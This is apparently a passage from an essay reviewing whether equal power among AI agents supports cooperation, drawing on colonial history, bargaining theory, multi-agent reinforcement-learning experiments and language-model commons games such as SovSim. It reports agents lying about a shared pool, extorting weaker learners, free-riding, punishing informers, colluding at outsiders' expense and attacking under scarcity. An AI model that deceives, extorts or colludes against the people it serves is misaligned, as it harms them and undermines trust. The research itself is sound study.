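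A few outsiders did better. Ethiopia defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, and Italy then recognized its independence. Ethiopia had the strength to make its resentment felt, which Hume thought was necessary for justice. Siam, now Thailand, lost territory to both Britain and France but survived between their colonies, partly because each preferred a buffer to a border with the other. Siam's survival gives some support to Brin's hope that humans could benefit from rivalry between AIs.

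These cases show that a norm among equals need not extend to anyone else, but not that parity caused the conquests. Portugal and Belgium's king were far weaker than Britain and still acquired enormous territories, so being accepted as a colonial power mattered more than being as strong as the others. Rivalry among the colonizers drove much of the partition, since each feared that the others would take whatever it left. A single dominant empire might have treated Africans just as badly.

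### How far AI agents resemble states

Unlike states, AIs can copy themselves. Backups make an AI harder to destroy in a surprise attack. But an AI that gains hardware can run more copies on it almost at once, whereas a state may need years to turn a conquered province into military strength. A small success could therefore shift the balance of power quickly, which makes a first strike more tempting. An agent that made an advance could also restore parity by giving its rivals a copy of it. Fearon notes that states have less motive for preventive war when they can transfer the sources of military power to each other.

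Rapid changes in capability make the analogy between states and AIs more worrying. Gibler describes the capabilities of states as largely static, but a developer can make an AI much more capable with a single update. Two AIs that are equal today may have little reason to expect to be equal next month, and in Fearon's model, an agent that expects to fall far behind has a reason to attack first. A developer that updates both AIs together avoids this problem, but their parity then depends on the developer.

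If agents could read each other's code, which isn't yet possible for large neural networks, private information and broken promises would cause them less trouble than they cause states. But agents would still face Japan's difficulty in 1904, because an agent that shows its code to prove that it is strong or trustworthy may also show its rivals how to defeat it.

Human owners make the largest difference for now. Most AI agents work under companies, courts and police, so unlike Fearon's gunslingers, they have a third party that can enforce agreements. But owners can also make conflict more likely. Fearon leaves out of his analysis wars that leaders start because they enjoy the gains while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, though he considers such wars very important in practice. An owner who orders an agent to attack a competitor is in a similar position if the agent or the public bears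 the losses.

Owners also decide what an agent has to gain or lose. An agent that wants only what its owner wants has no grievance about its own share, so Powell's mismatch would have to arise between the owners. As long as humans control the hardware and make the laws, they are in a much stronger position than the peoples whose land the Berlin Conference divided. Humans could lose that position even if the AIs remained equal to each other.

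## Experiments with reinforcement-learning agents

Researchers can change the relative strengths of simulated agents and rerun the simulation, which they can't do with the great powers of the nineteenth century. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in the same simulated world. Each has a policy, usually a small neural network that turns what the agent observes into an action, and training makes an action more likely when reward follows it. Most agents learn as if the others were a fixed part of the environment, even though the others are learning too.

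In most of these experiments, the agents have the same abilities, payoffs and learning method, and differ only in their random starting points. Researchers have therefore been testing parity for years, usually without intending to, and have found that selfish learners with equal powers often end up defecting.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained pairs of ordinary learners on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.96. With their payoffs, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation at any discount factor of at least 0.5. The agents still averaged −1.98 points a round, close to the −2 for mutual defection and well below the −1 for mutual cooperation. Early in training, a partner acts more or less at random, so defecting against it scores higher and brings no retaliation. Both agents can learn to defect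 before either learns to reciprocate.

### Cooperation as a course of behaviour

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent cooperates or defects in a single move. A fishing crew cooperates or defects through how it fishes over a whole season, and it must also learn how to fish. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced a model for such situations in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They trained some agents in conditions that made them peaceful and others in conditions that made them aggressive, then matched the resulting policies and averaged the scores. These averages give the payoffs, over a whole course of behaviour, for mutual cooperation (R), mutual defection (P), defecting against a cooperator (T) and cooperating with a defector (S). The game is a sequential social dilemma if R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S.

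In the Gathering game, two agents collect apples, and each can use a beam to knock the other out of the game temporarily. A hit earns no direct reward, but it lets the attacker collect all the apples while the other agent is gone. The agents became more aggressive when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the victim for longer. The second result is some evidence against the parity argument, because the agents attacked more when they could do each other more harm.

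In Wolfpack, two wolves chase one prey, and each scores more if both are nearby when one catches it. Gathering and Wolfpack can both have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, yet a larger neural network made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. In Gathering, aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and in Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone. Greater capability helped agents with the harder behaviour in each game, so its effect can't be predicted from the payoffs alone.

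More patient agents defected more in both games. In Gathering, the benefit of knocking out a rival comes later, so patience makes attacking more attractive, whereas in the theory of repeated games patience supports cooperation.

### A commons shared by armed equals

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put a group of agents in an orchard. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers during the game. Each agent can fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps.

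At first the agents wandered at random and the orchard stayed healthy. After about 900 games they had become efficient pickers and were destroying it, and their harvests fell to a low of less than half what they had collected at random. Then they learned to use the beam on competitors. As fighting spread, harvests recovered to slightly above their original level. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents depleted the orchard much more.

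Equal power to hurt each other saved the commons, but Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to the fighting itself, which kept enough agents out of the game for the apples to grow back. The agents fired more as training went on, whereas armed equals should hold their fire according to the parity argument.

The researchers also tried a very unequal group, in which only one of twelve agents had a beam. That agent took over a territory, kept others out and harvested it sustainably. It earned more than the other eleven, which generally stripped the rest of the map.

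Equal abilities didn't guarantee equal results either. Every agent had a beam, but on maps with walled regions, the first to learn to guard an entrance could take most of the apples for a long time. Where one region was also more fertile, the other agents never caught up.

### Penalties for unequal rewards

To get cooperation more reliably, researchers have changed what the agents want or how they learn. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, added a dislike of inequality. If rᵢ is agent i's own reward and N is the number of agents, the agent learns to maximize

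Uᵢ = rᵢ − (αᵢ/(N−1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − (βᵢ/(N−1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0).

The first sum penalizes an agent for being behind others, and the second penalizes it for being ahead. Because agents collect rewards at different times, the experiments compare running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less.

The two penalties worked in different games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody removes waste from a river, which earns the cleaner nothing. When all five agents disliked being ahead, two of them cleaned consistently and the group did well. But most of the group had to share this dislike, because selfish agents could easily exploit the others. In Harvest, a version of the orchard game, an agent could give up 1 point to fine another 50. A single agent that disliked being behind was enough to make the harvest sustainable, although the group lost many points to fines.

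Cooperation in Harvest therefore didn't require the agents to have the same motives. But both penalties depend on the agents facing the same conditions, because otherwise a gap in reward may not mean that an agent is behaving badly. Hughes and colleagues also tested a game in which one player starts with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer player can press a button that removes the richer player's remaining apples, but gains nothing by doing so. Agents that disliked being behind pressed the button.

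The formula explains why. Suppose the poorer player has 5 apples and the richer one has 10. With α = 5 and β = 0.05, the values that worked best for Hughes and colleagues, the poorer player's score is 5 − 5 × 5 = −20. If it could destroy all 10 of the other's apples, its score would rise to 5 − 0.05 × 5 = 4.75.

### Unequal agents in the same games

Demir and colleagues used two games, Coins and Harvest, to test whether such rules survive inequality. In Coins, a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins. An agent earns 1 point for any coin, but if it takes a coin of the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points, so agents cooperate by leaving those coins alone. Their version of Harvest has ten agents, which can zap each other out of the game for 25 steps.

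They then made the agents unequal in four ways and ran each experiment ten times. The table compares ordinary selfish learners, learners with the inequality penalties above, and learners with a corrected version of those penalties.

| What differs between agents | Selfish learners | Penalties on raw rewards | Corrected penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins: one agent earns 1.5 a coin, the other 0.5 | Took every coin and averaged about 0 | Cooperated partly, with most trouble for the high-reward agent | Each took only its own coins |
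| Coins: when one agent takes the other's coin, only its own colour appears for 25 steps | Both acted selfishly | Cooperated more | Cooperated fully, and much sooner |
| Harvest: five agents earn 1.5 an apple, five earn 0.5 | Stripped the orchard, and low-reward agents zapped more | Low-reward agents stopped moving | Both types harvested, with less zapping |
| Harvest: five agents have a wider beam | Fought, with the wide beams hitting more | Earned more, but the gap between types grew | Fought much less, and the gap closed |

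Selfish learners in the first row average about zero because their gains and losses cancel. If both agents take every coin they can reach, half of the coins each one picks up belong to the other. The high-reward agent loses 3 points when the other takes its coin, and the low-reward agent loses 1.

In the second row, the agent with the extra power earned less than its ordinary partner. It took its partner's coins, which filled the board with coins of its own colour, and the partner then took most of those.

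Penalties on raw rewards can push unequal agents to defect even when everyone is behaving well. If each of the ten Harvest agents picks an apple every ten steps on average, then with Demir and colleagues' settings the penalty takes about 1.5 points a step from each low-reward agent, which earns only 0.05 points a step from apples. Zapping one high-reward agent would save the low-reward agent roughly 6.6 points over the next 25 steps, as much as it gets from 13 apples.

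In the experiments, the low-reward agents under this penalty stopped moving instead, and the high-reward agents took the apples. But a similar rule, called social value orientation, did produce the attacks. A designer picks a target ratio between an agent's own reward and the average reward of the others, and the agent loses points for deviating from that ratio. With a target of equal rewards, both types of agent zapped equally often, but high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues infer that the low-reward agents were singling out the high-reward ones.

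Their main correction is to compare each agent with its own best and worst results. If eᵢ is the agent's running total, the rule uses

êᵢ = (eᵢ − eᵢᵐⁱⁿ)/(eᵢᵐᵃˣ − eᵢᵐⁱⁿ),

where the minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest totals that the agent has had so far. Demir and colleagues illustrate the idea with two prisoners, one of whom gets five extra years whatever happens because of an earlier conviction. If that prisoner betrays a silent partner, the betrayer serves five years and the partner three. On raw rewards, the betrayer looks like the victim. After normalization, the betrayer scores 1 and the partner scores 0.

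They also gave agents with more influence a heavier penalty, and made agents use those they could see to learn how distant agents were doing. The corrected rules led to more cooperation in all four games, but the main experiments combined all three changes, so they can't show how much each one helped. A designer also had to know which agents were advantaged. In Coins, for instance, the high-reward agent's penalty had three times the weight of the low-reward agent's.

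Both uncorrected rules improved on selfish learning in ordinary Harvest, where the agents are equal. Parity therefore made a difference through a rule that a designer had built for equals, but it did not help selfish learners in this way.

### Learning that anticipates the other's learning

Foerster and colleagues left the agents' rewards alone and changed how they learn. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy to do better against its partner's current policy. Their method, called LOLA, adjusts the policy to do better against the partner as it will be after its own next step of learning. If θ¹ and θ² are the two agents' policies and V¹ is the first agent's expected total reward, the first agent tries to increase

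V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²),

where Δθ² is the change that it expects its partner to make. The agent can therefore take into account that defecting now will teach its partner to defect. In 81 per cent of cases, pairs of LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat, the strategy of the reciprocators in the evolutionary models.

The paper also includes a comparison that is rare in this field, with matched and mismatched learners playing the same game.

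| Pair | Average points a round |
|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | −1.99 each |
| One ordinary learner and one LOLA agent | −1.54 for the ordinary learner, −1.28 for LOLA |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.04 each |

If only the average ability of a pair mattered, the mixed pair should score about halfway between the two matched pairs, or −1.52 per agent. It averaged −1.41. The only visible harm from inequality here was that the better learner got a larger share, and the weaker learner still did better with a stronger partner than with an equal. The comparison covers only one game and only inequality in learning ability, since the payoffs were the same for everyone.

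LOLA doesn't depend on the agents being alike. It assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022), a later paper on the method, points out that this assumption is false when two LOLA agents meet. It calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" and traces it to each agent expecting to shape the other without adapting in return. LOLA works best when an agent can see its partner's policy. In Coins, LOLA agents with this access took their own colour about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent when they had to infer the policy from behaviour.

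Reciprocity also requires that the partner can repay what it receives. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2022) describes circular dilemmas in which A can help B, B can help C, and only C can help A. Ordinary tit-for-tat fails here, even if all three are equally capable, because B has no help to give A or withhold from it. The paper's agents instead track who is helping whom around the whole circle. They did better than selfish agents but had trouble working out who could help whom.

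### Mutual extortion

The best support for the parity argument comes from recent work on agents that can exploit each other. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) showed that agents that anticipate how others learn will extort ordinary learners, keeping them cooperating while taking the larger share. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues then tested what happens when both agents are vulnerable to extortion.

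The agents played 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. Each learner played half of its games with another learner and half with players that never learned, whose chances of cooperating depended only on the previous round. The learners had to work out from a partner's moves what kind of player it was, and adapt during the game. Adapting "in context" means that the agent changes its behaviour in response to what it has just seen, without any change to its neural network.

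The learners came to cooperate with each other. Without the simple players, they defected. They also defected when told at the start who their partner was. In both cases, they no longer needed to infer a partner's strategy.

Weis and colleagues then studied the steps of this process separately. They first trained an agent against the simple players, so that it learned to adapt to whomever it met, and froze its network. A new agent trained against the frozen one learned to extort it, because an agent that adapts can be led into accepting a bad deal. Finally, they trained two extortionists against each other. Each pushed the other to be more cooperative, and the two ended up cooperating.

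Exploitation followed when only one side could keep learning, and cooperation followed when both could. This is close to what the parity argument predicts, and the experiment tests the mechanism as well as the result. But parity wasn't enough, since equal learners that had only met each other defected. The shift from extortion to cooperation was also fragile. With a more standard learning method, some pairs of extortionists moved towards cooperation and then fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random starting point. All the learners used the same small type of network, so the experiment doesn't show how large a difference in ability would let one side extort the other permanently.

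### Learned punishment

None of the agents so far had norms in the full sense of shared expectations about what deserves punishment. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that could acquire them. Every agent sees a public record of who punished whom and in what situation, and learns from it to predict whether the group would punish a given behaviour. It gets a small bonus for punishing what the group punishes and a penalty for punishing anything else.

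In one of their games, agents plant red, green or blue berries, and each colour grows faster the more of it there is. Half the agents get double the reward from red berries and half from green. Everyone gains if the group settles on one colour, but each agent would rather eat than plant. Groups with the new learning rule were more likely to settle on a colour, and they earned more, even after subtracting what they lost through punishment. Agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves did better than agents without the rule, but not as well as those with the public record.

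The agents had different tastes, so this method doesn't need shared tastes. It relies on every agent having a built-in motive to punish along with the group, and all the agents had equal power to punish.

Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. If agents happened to plant blue early and punished those who didn't, the rule reinforced the habit. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, found that a pointless rule can be useful. Their agents learned to enforce a taboo on poisonous berries more quickly and stably when there was also a taboo on a harmless berry, probably because the second taboo gave them more practice at enforcement.

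A public record of misconduct helped equal agents police each other, which is encouraging for Brin's plan. But agents that learn to punish whatever their peers punish could just as easily learn to punish informers.

Norms may also differ with an agent's position in the network. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), ten agents that could all interact with each other converged on the same way of using reputations. When a few agents had many connections and the rest had few, the two groups developed different patterns. The well-connected agents received gossip from many sources, while the others relied on their own experience and local information.

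### From grid worlds to deployed agents

Researchers can change one thing in a simulation and run it again, which gives good evidence about causes inside that simulation. It is hard to know which simulation a deployed system resembles, and this matters because more capable agents cooperated more in Wolfpack but less in Gathering.

The agents are also very different from current AI systems. Leibo and colleagues used networks with two layers of 32 units, and their agents began with no knowledge of the game or of each other. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about cooperation and betrayal before it plays, and its developer has usually trained it to be helpful. It may therefore avoid the early slide into defection, which experiments where language models share a common resource can test more directly. Perolat and colleagues note that their agents can't bargain,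 reason about each other's thoughts or appeal to an official. Agents with these abilities might end the fighting in the orchard by agreeing on quotas.

Most of these agents also learned alongside their partners over thousands of games, whereas an agent that a company deploys will often meet strangers. *NormGym* (2026) offers a way to study such encounters by placing a newcomer in a community with one of 50 hidden norms. The newcomer has to work out the norm from what others do and what they get punished for. The norms are invented, so a model can't recall them from its training.

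These worlds, like the experiments with people, contain no outsiders, which is a larger gap in what they can show about human safety. Reinforcement-learning agents that set prices do affect outsiders, because they can cooperate at their customers' expense.

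## Language-model agents sharing a common resource

Unlike the agents in the orchard, a language model receives written rules before it takes anything, and its training text includes plenty about overfishing. If roughly equal language-model agents still deplete a shared resource, ignorance of the rules is a less likely explanation.

The most direct test so far is SovSim, Borah's simulation, which runs the same models as equals and as unequals. Four agents, all copies of one model, share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. In each round an agent takes between $0 and $30, in steps of $3. What remains then doubles, up to a maximum of $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool is gone for good. An agent that takes z earns

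z/3 + (what remains in the pool)/4.

An agent that takes $3 more gains $1 directly, but everyone's share of the remainder falls by $0.75. The taker ends up $0.25 better off, the other three lose $2.25 between them, and the group loses $2 in that round. Each agent earns $30 a round if all four take nothing, but $10 if all four take the maximum, which also ends the game.

### Equals, bosses and kings

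In the first version, four equal agents choose how much to take at the same time. In the second, three workers choose first, and a boss sees what they took before taking up to $30. In the third, three peasants choose first, and a king can then take everything that is left. The fourth is the same, except that the king first tells the peasants how big the pool is and can lie about it.

Borah ran each version five times with each of eleven models. The table shows how many of the five runs lasted all twelve rounds.

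| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

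The survival rate fell by an average of 34.5 per cent with a boss, 72.7 per cent with a king and 87.3 per cent with a king who could lie, compared with the same model's record among equals. At first sight, this strongly supports the parity argument. The models, the pool and the payoff formula stayed the same, so the changes in the rules caused the collapses.

Some models did not fit this pattern. Groups of o4-mini ruined the pool in three of five runs even as equals. Six models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, never lost the pool under a boss. With Gemini 3.1 Flash, the peasants took more than an equal share in every round, but the king kept the pool going by holding back in about eleven of every twelve rounds.

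The pool can also survive under an unfair arrangement. The GPT-5 boss took about $30 in every round, and its workers took about $9 each. That leaves $63, enough to refill the pool, and gives the boss $25.75 a round and each worker $18.75. This group earned slightly more in total than the group of GPT-5 equals because it took slightly less from the pool.

### Inequality or a missing limit

Unlike a peasant, a king moves last, knows what the others took, and has no limit on how much it can take. All three are inequalities, the first two of position and information, but the third also removes a rule that was protecting the pool. Comparing kings with equals therefore can't separate the effect of inequality from the effect of removing that rule.

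The boss comparison is cleaner because the boss has the same $30 limit as everyone else. For six of the models, Borah estimated that adding a boss shortened the game by an average of 3.2 rounds and that removing the boss's limit shortened it by another 3.7, so the missing limit accounted for slightly more than half of the king's effect. Four equals without a limit might do just as badly, since any one of them could take far more than the pool can sustain, but Borah didn't test that version. Borah also didn't test having the four agents take turns going last, which would have kept the order of moves but removed the lasting advantage.

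Borah replaced the words "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, in case the original words might have prompted the models to act out a story. The results barely changed. GPT-4o's groups still survived every time, and GPT-4o mini's collapsed in about one round.

The power to lie made less difference than its frequent use might suggest. In six models, kings announced a false figure in 94 per cent of rounds, though their instructions said the figure didn't have to be true and asked for a strategy. The lying shortened the game by another 0.7 rounds on average, which could easily be chance, but it did make the split of the money more unequal.

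Each cell also has only five runs, and the effective sample is even smaller because many runs came out the same. Borah had set the models to pick their most likely next word each time. Mistral's and Gemma's kings, for example, ended every game in the first round. Borah repeated the equal and king versions with more randomness for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The gap between equals and kings remained for GPT-4o mini at every setting, while GPT-4o's groups lost the pool under a king in one run out of five at the two highest settings.

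All four agents in a group were the same model, which is a larger problem for the parity argument. They had unequal rights and information but equal capability, and Brin's argument relies mostly on equal capability. The agents also couldn't talk to or punish each other. A worker who resented the boss could respond only by taking more, which hurt the other workers too. So SovSim shows what happens when one agent gets an advantage that the others can't counter, but not what happens when a stronger agent faces weaker ones that can organize.

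### Why equals held back and kings didn't

Suppose four equal agents each take $15. The remaining $60 doubles to $120, and each agent earns $20. An agent that takes $30 instead earns $21.25, but the pool recovers only to $90. If everyone then returns to $15, that agent earns $12.50 in the next round, so it gains $1.25 and then loses $7.50 even though nobody retaliates. Until the last round, a selfish agent that looks ahead and expects the others to take $15 has no reason to take more.

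Taking less than $15 is the real sacrifice in this game, because the group would earn more that way but each agent is still tempted to take a little extra. Equal agents running on GPT-4o did this to some extent and earned $1,052 between them. Those running on Llama, Grok and Gemini 3.1 Flash earned exactly $920, which is the total if everyone takes $15 for eleven rounds and $30 in the twelfth. Borah lists no over-taking among equals, but these agents exceeded their share in 8.3 per cent of rounds, or one in twelve, which fits taking extra in the last round. A perfect survival record is therefore better evidence of foresight than of a cooperative norm.

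A king who plans ahead also has a reason to hold back. If the peasants take $12 each, $84 is left. The king can take it all and earn $28 once, or take $24, earn $23 and have a full pool in the next round. GPT-4o's kings behaved roughly this way. In the runs Borah describes, they took about $15 a round until round eleven and about $75 in round twelve, reasoning that there was "no need to consider sustainability or regeneration" in the final month.

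Borah identifies three ways the other groups failed, based on the agents' written reasoning. GPT-4o mini's king calculated its payoff for the current round only. In one run, it took $72 of the $78 the peasants had left. Llama's agents meant to be moderate but didn't adjust as the pool shrank. The peasants took $45 and the king $60 in the first round, which left a pool of $30 for the second, and the peasants then took $27 of that.

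The third failure gives the parity argument its best support. Peasants running on o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 often reasoned that the king would take whatever they left, so they took the maximum first. This resembles what Hobbes called anticipation, except that the weak struck first. The king's right to take everything did harm before the king used it, whereas equals with a $30 limit had less to fear from each other.

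### The experiment with people

*Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011) reported the original experiment, which had 280 participants in 70 groups of four. Borah copied its payoffs but had the models play twelve rounds. The original games lasted a single round, so a person who took everything gave up no future income. Over twelve rounds, most of the models playing king reduced their own payoffs by grabbing early.

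Cox and colleagues also ran each game in two forms with the same payoffs. In one, the $120 belonged to the group and people took from it. In the other, each person started with $30 and chose how much to put into a common fund. Borah reports that human kings took an average of $18.16 in the first form and $0.63 in the second. They had the same power in both, so how much they took seems to have depended on whose money they thought it was.

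Borah compares the models with the first of these figures and finds GPT-4o's king the most human because it took $17.40 in the first round. This comparison is doubtful because Borah also reports that the human peasants left $13.41 in the pool for the king, while three peasants who can take at most $30 each must leave at least $30 of the $120. The human figures probably measure something else, such as what people took or left relative to a $30 share. Until someone checks them against the original data, they can't show whether models handle power better or worse than people do.

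### Equals that emptied the lake

In an earlier simulation, equality among agents wasn't enough to produce cooperative norms. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, had five copies of a model share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents chose their catches privately, saw what everyone had caught and then talked. The remaining fish then doubled, up to 100 tons, so the five agents could each catch 10 tons a month indefinitely. Two other versions used the same arithmetic for sheep on a pasture and factories on a river.

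Most of the fifteen models failed to sustain the resource. The smaller ones typically used it up in the first month, which gave each agent about 20 units instead of the 120 it could have had over the year. GPT-4o did best, and its groups lasted all twelve months in 53 per cent of runs. These models are old now, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. But many groups collapsed even though their agents had equal capability, equal rights and a way to talk.

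The agents' main difficulty was working out the consequences of their choices. Piatti and colleagues separately tested whether each model could choose a sustainable catch, and the scores accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in how long groups lasted. Adding one sentence to each agent's memory, stating how much the group could take before the stock would shrink, kept groups going for four more months on average without changing any agent's power. Among the better models, agents that couldn't talk to each other overused the resource by 22 per cent more than those that could.

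Piatti and colleagues also added a newcomer to groups of four GPT-4o agents that had had three months to settle. The newcomer also ran on GPT-4o but was instructed to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent. In one successful run, the group persuaded the newcomer to take smaller catches, but equal capability didn't reliably let the others control it.

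In the river version, such a group can succeed at an outsider's expense. Each pallet of goods pollutes 1 per cent of the water, and the clean water doubles each month. The factories score highest when they pollute half the river every month, because it recovers in time for them to do it again. The game does not include people living downstream, who would judge this outcome differently.

Groups of equal GPT-4o agents survived every time in SovSim but only about half the time in this fishing game. Equality can't explain the gap, because the agents were equals in both games. Many details differ, including the instructions and possibly the version of the model. SovSim also rewards agents for what they leave in the pool, whereas a fish left in the lake is worth nothing until somebody catches it.

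### Free riders among equals

Contributing to a shared fund raises the same problem. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each agent got 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a common project. The game multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally, so in a full group of seven, a contributor got back about 0.23 of each token it gave.

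Each agent also chose between two groups before contributing. In one group, members could spend a token to reward another member with one token or punish them by taking away three. Members of the other group could do neither.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. They counted an agent as a free rider in any round where it gave 5 tokens or fewer.

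| Model | Type | Average contribution | Free riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ordinary | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | Ordinary | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview (one run) | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% |
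| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% |

People in a similar experiment gave 18.3 tokens on average. Every group in the table consisted of equals, yet free riding ranged from none of the choices to more than two thirds. The lowest contributors often explained that giving nothing would maximize their own payoff.

The evidence that reasoning itself causes free riding is weaker than the paper's title implies. The o1 models free-rode heavily, but o3-mini hardly did so at low and medium effort, where it tended to give about half its tokens whatever the others did. The high-effort result comes from a single run. Reasoning models also differ from ordinary ones in the rest of their training. Still, the results do not support the idea that equals will cooperate once they can reason well enough to see the benefits.

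The parity argument also depends on agents punishing defectors, and these agents mostly preferred not to. People in the earlier experiment punished 1.66 times for each reward they gave. None of the models punished as often as it rewarded, and GPT-4o's ratio of punishments to rewards rounded to 0.00. The game also reshuffled the agents' names every round, so an agent couldn't recognize a partner from an earlier round and reciprocate.

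Two models, Llama and GPT-4o mini, appear in both this experiment and SovSim. Llama contributed the most here and GPT-4o mini never free-rode, but groups of each model lost the pool in every SovSim run with a king. Good behaviour among equals was a poor guide to how groups of the same model would manage when one member had unlimited power. This supports the cautious version of the parity claim, that people shouldn't give one agent such power merely because it cooperates without it. It doesn't show that equality caused the good behaviour.

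### Conventions, norms and punished punishers

Equal agents readily agree on conventions. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes an experiment in which Ashery and colleagues paired up agents from a population of 24 and had each pick one of ten names. Both agents gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The populations settled on a shared name without anyone in charge, and the name varied from run to run. But an agent gains nothing by breaking such a convention, so the experiment doesn't test whether equal agents follow a norm when they could gain by breaking it.

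Anagnou and Salge propose a stricter test, under which a pattern counts as a norm only if agents enforce it and similar groups could have settled on a different one. Researchers can check the first condition by removing the agents' means of rewarding and punishing each other and seeing whether the pattern disappears. They can check the second by rerunning the experiment to see whether other patterns emerge. Many of the equal agents in SovSim took $15, but this pattern would probably fail the test because the agents had no separate means of punishment and $15 can be worked out from the pool's arithmetic alone.

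Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, built a commons in which agents have more ways to develop norms. Agents choose how hard to harvest, can give up some of their own payoff to punish others, and see how well some of their peers are doing. Each agent also proposes a rule in ordinary language, and the group votes on which one to adopt. The agents don't know the payoff formula, so they have to infer the effects of harvesting and punishing from experience.

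Gupta and colleagues first ran the simulation with ten simple programs instead of language models. Cooperation faded after they switched off punishment in round 15, as it does in experiments with people. This result passes the first part of Anagnou and Salge's test. When the researchers used language models, the models differed systematically in how well they sustained cooperation and formed norms, even though all had the same powers to vote and punish.

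Punishment can also protect the wrong norm. The political scientist Robert Axelrod suggested that groups can sustain punishment through a metanorm of punishing those who fail to punish defectors. Anagnou and Salge report that Horiguchi and colleagues (2024) got language-model agents to develop metanorms. But when the instructions made the agents very bold and vengeful, cheating became almost universal in two of ten runs, and agents that punished cheats were punished themselves. The other agents treated such punishment as "behavior that disrupted order".

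Two runs with unusual instructions show that this can happen, but not how often. The possibility is a danger for Brin's informers. If most of the other AIs cheat, they have the motive and the combined strength to punish an informer, and an informer that is only equal to each of them will find it harder to resist them all.

### Who decides what is at stake

More broadly, Anagnou and Salge criticize researchers for usually supplying the stakes themselves. Vallinder and Hughes told their agents to maximize the units they held at the end. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave no such instruction but told the agents how the game would calculate their payoffs, and a model probably recognizes a public goods game from its training text. The results then follow largely from the payoffs, as game theory would predict. They show that language models can maintain a norm when they have something to gain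 or lose, but not what the models would treat as valuable without being told.

The same criticism applies to SovSim, since every agent's instructions contain the payoff formula. The comparison between equals and bosses is still valid because both groups got the same formula, but the behaviour of either group may not carry over outside the game. A company might tell a purchasing agent to "get a good deal" while the agent's training also inclines it to be helpful to the supplier's agent. Nobody has assigned a numerical value to either aim, so a researcher can't use a payoff table to predict the likely norm. Gupta and colleagues partly address this problem by hiding the formula, but their agents still starve if their wealth falls below zero.

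Some evidence suggests that models come to a group already inclined to conform. Anagnou and Salge cite experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which models often gave up a correct answer when the other participants in a simulated conversation all gave the same wrong one. In a later study by Bito and colleagues, five of six models conformed more when there were social stakes, for instance when their votes had their names on them. This tendency could help equals maintain a bad norm as easily as a good one.

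Another result bears on how agents might treat people outside their group. Laurito and colleagues asked models to choose between product descriptions, paper abstracts and film summaries written by people and by language models. The models preferred the machine-written versions more often than human raters did, with no incentive to do so. If purchasing agents share this preference, they could favour sellers that use AI without agreeing to.

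Masumori and Ikegami told agents in a simulated landscape only that they would die if their energy ran out. Under extreme scarcity, agents using the strongest models tested attacked others at rates of more than 80 per cent. Hume expected the rules of property to lapse in a famine, even among equals. Anagnou and Salge think these agents had something like a stake in survival, which the models picked up from human writing. But the instructions mentioned death, so the experimenters supplied part of that stake.

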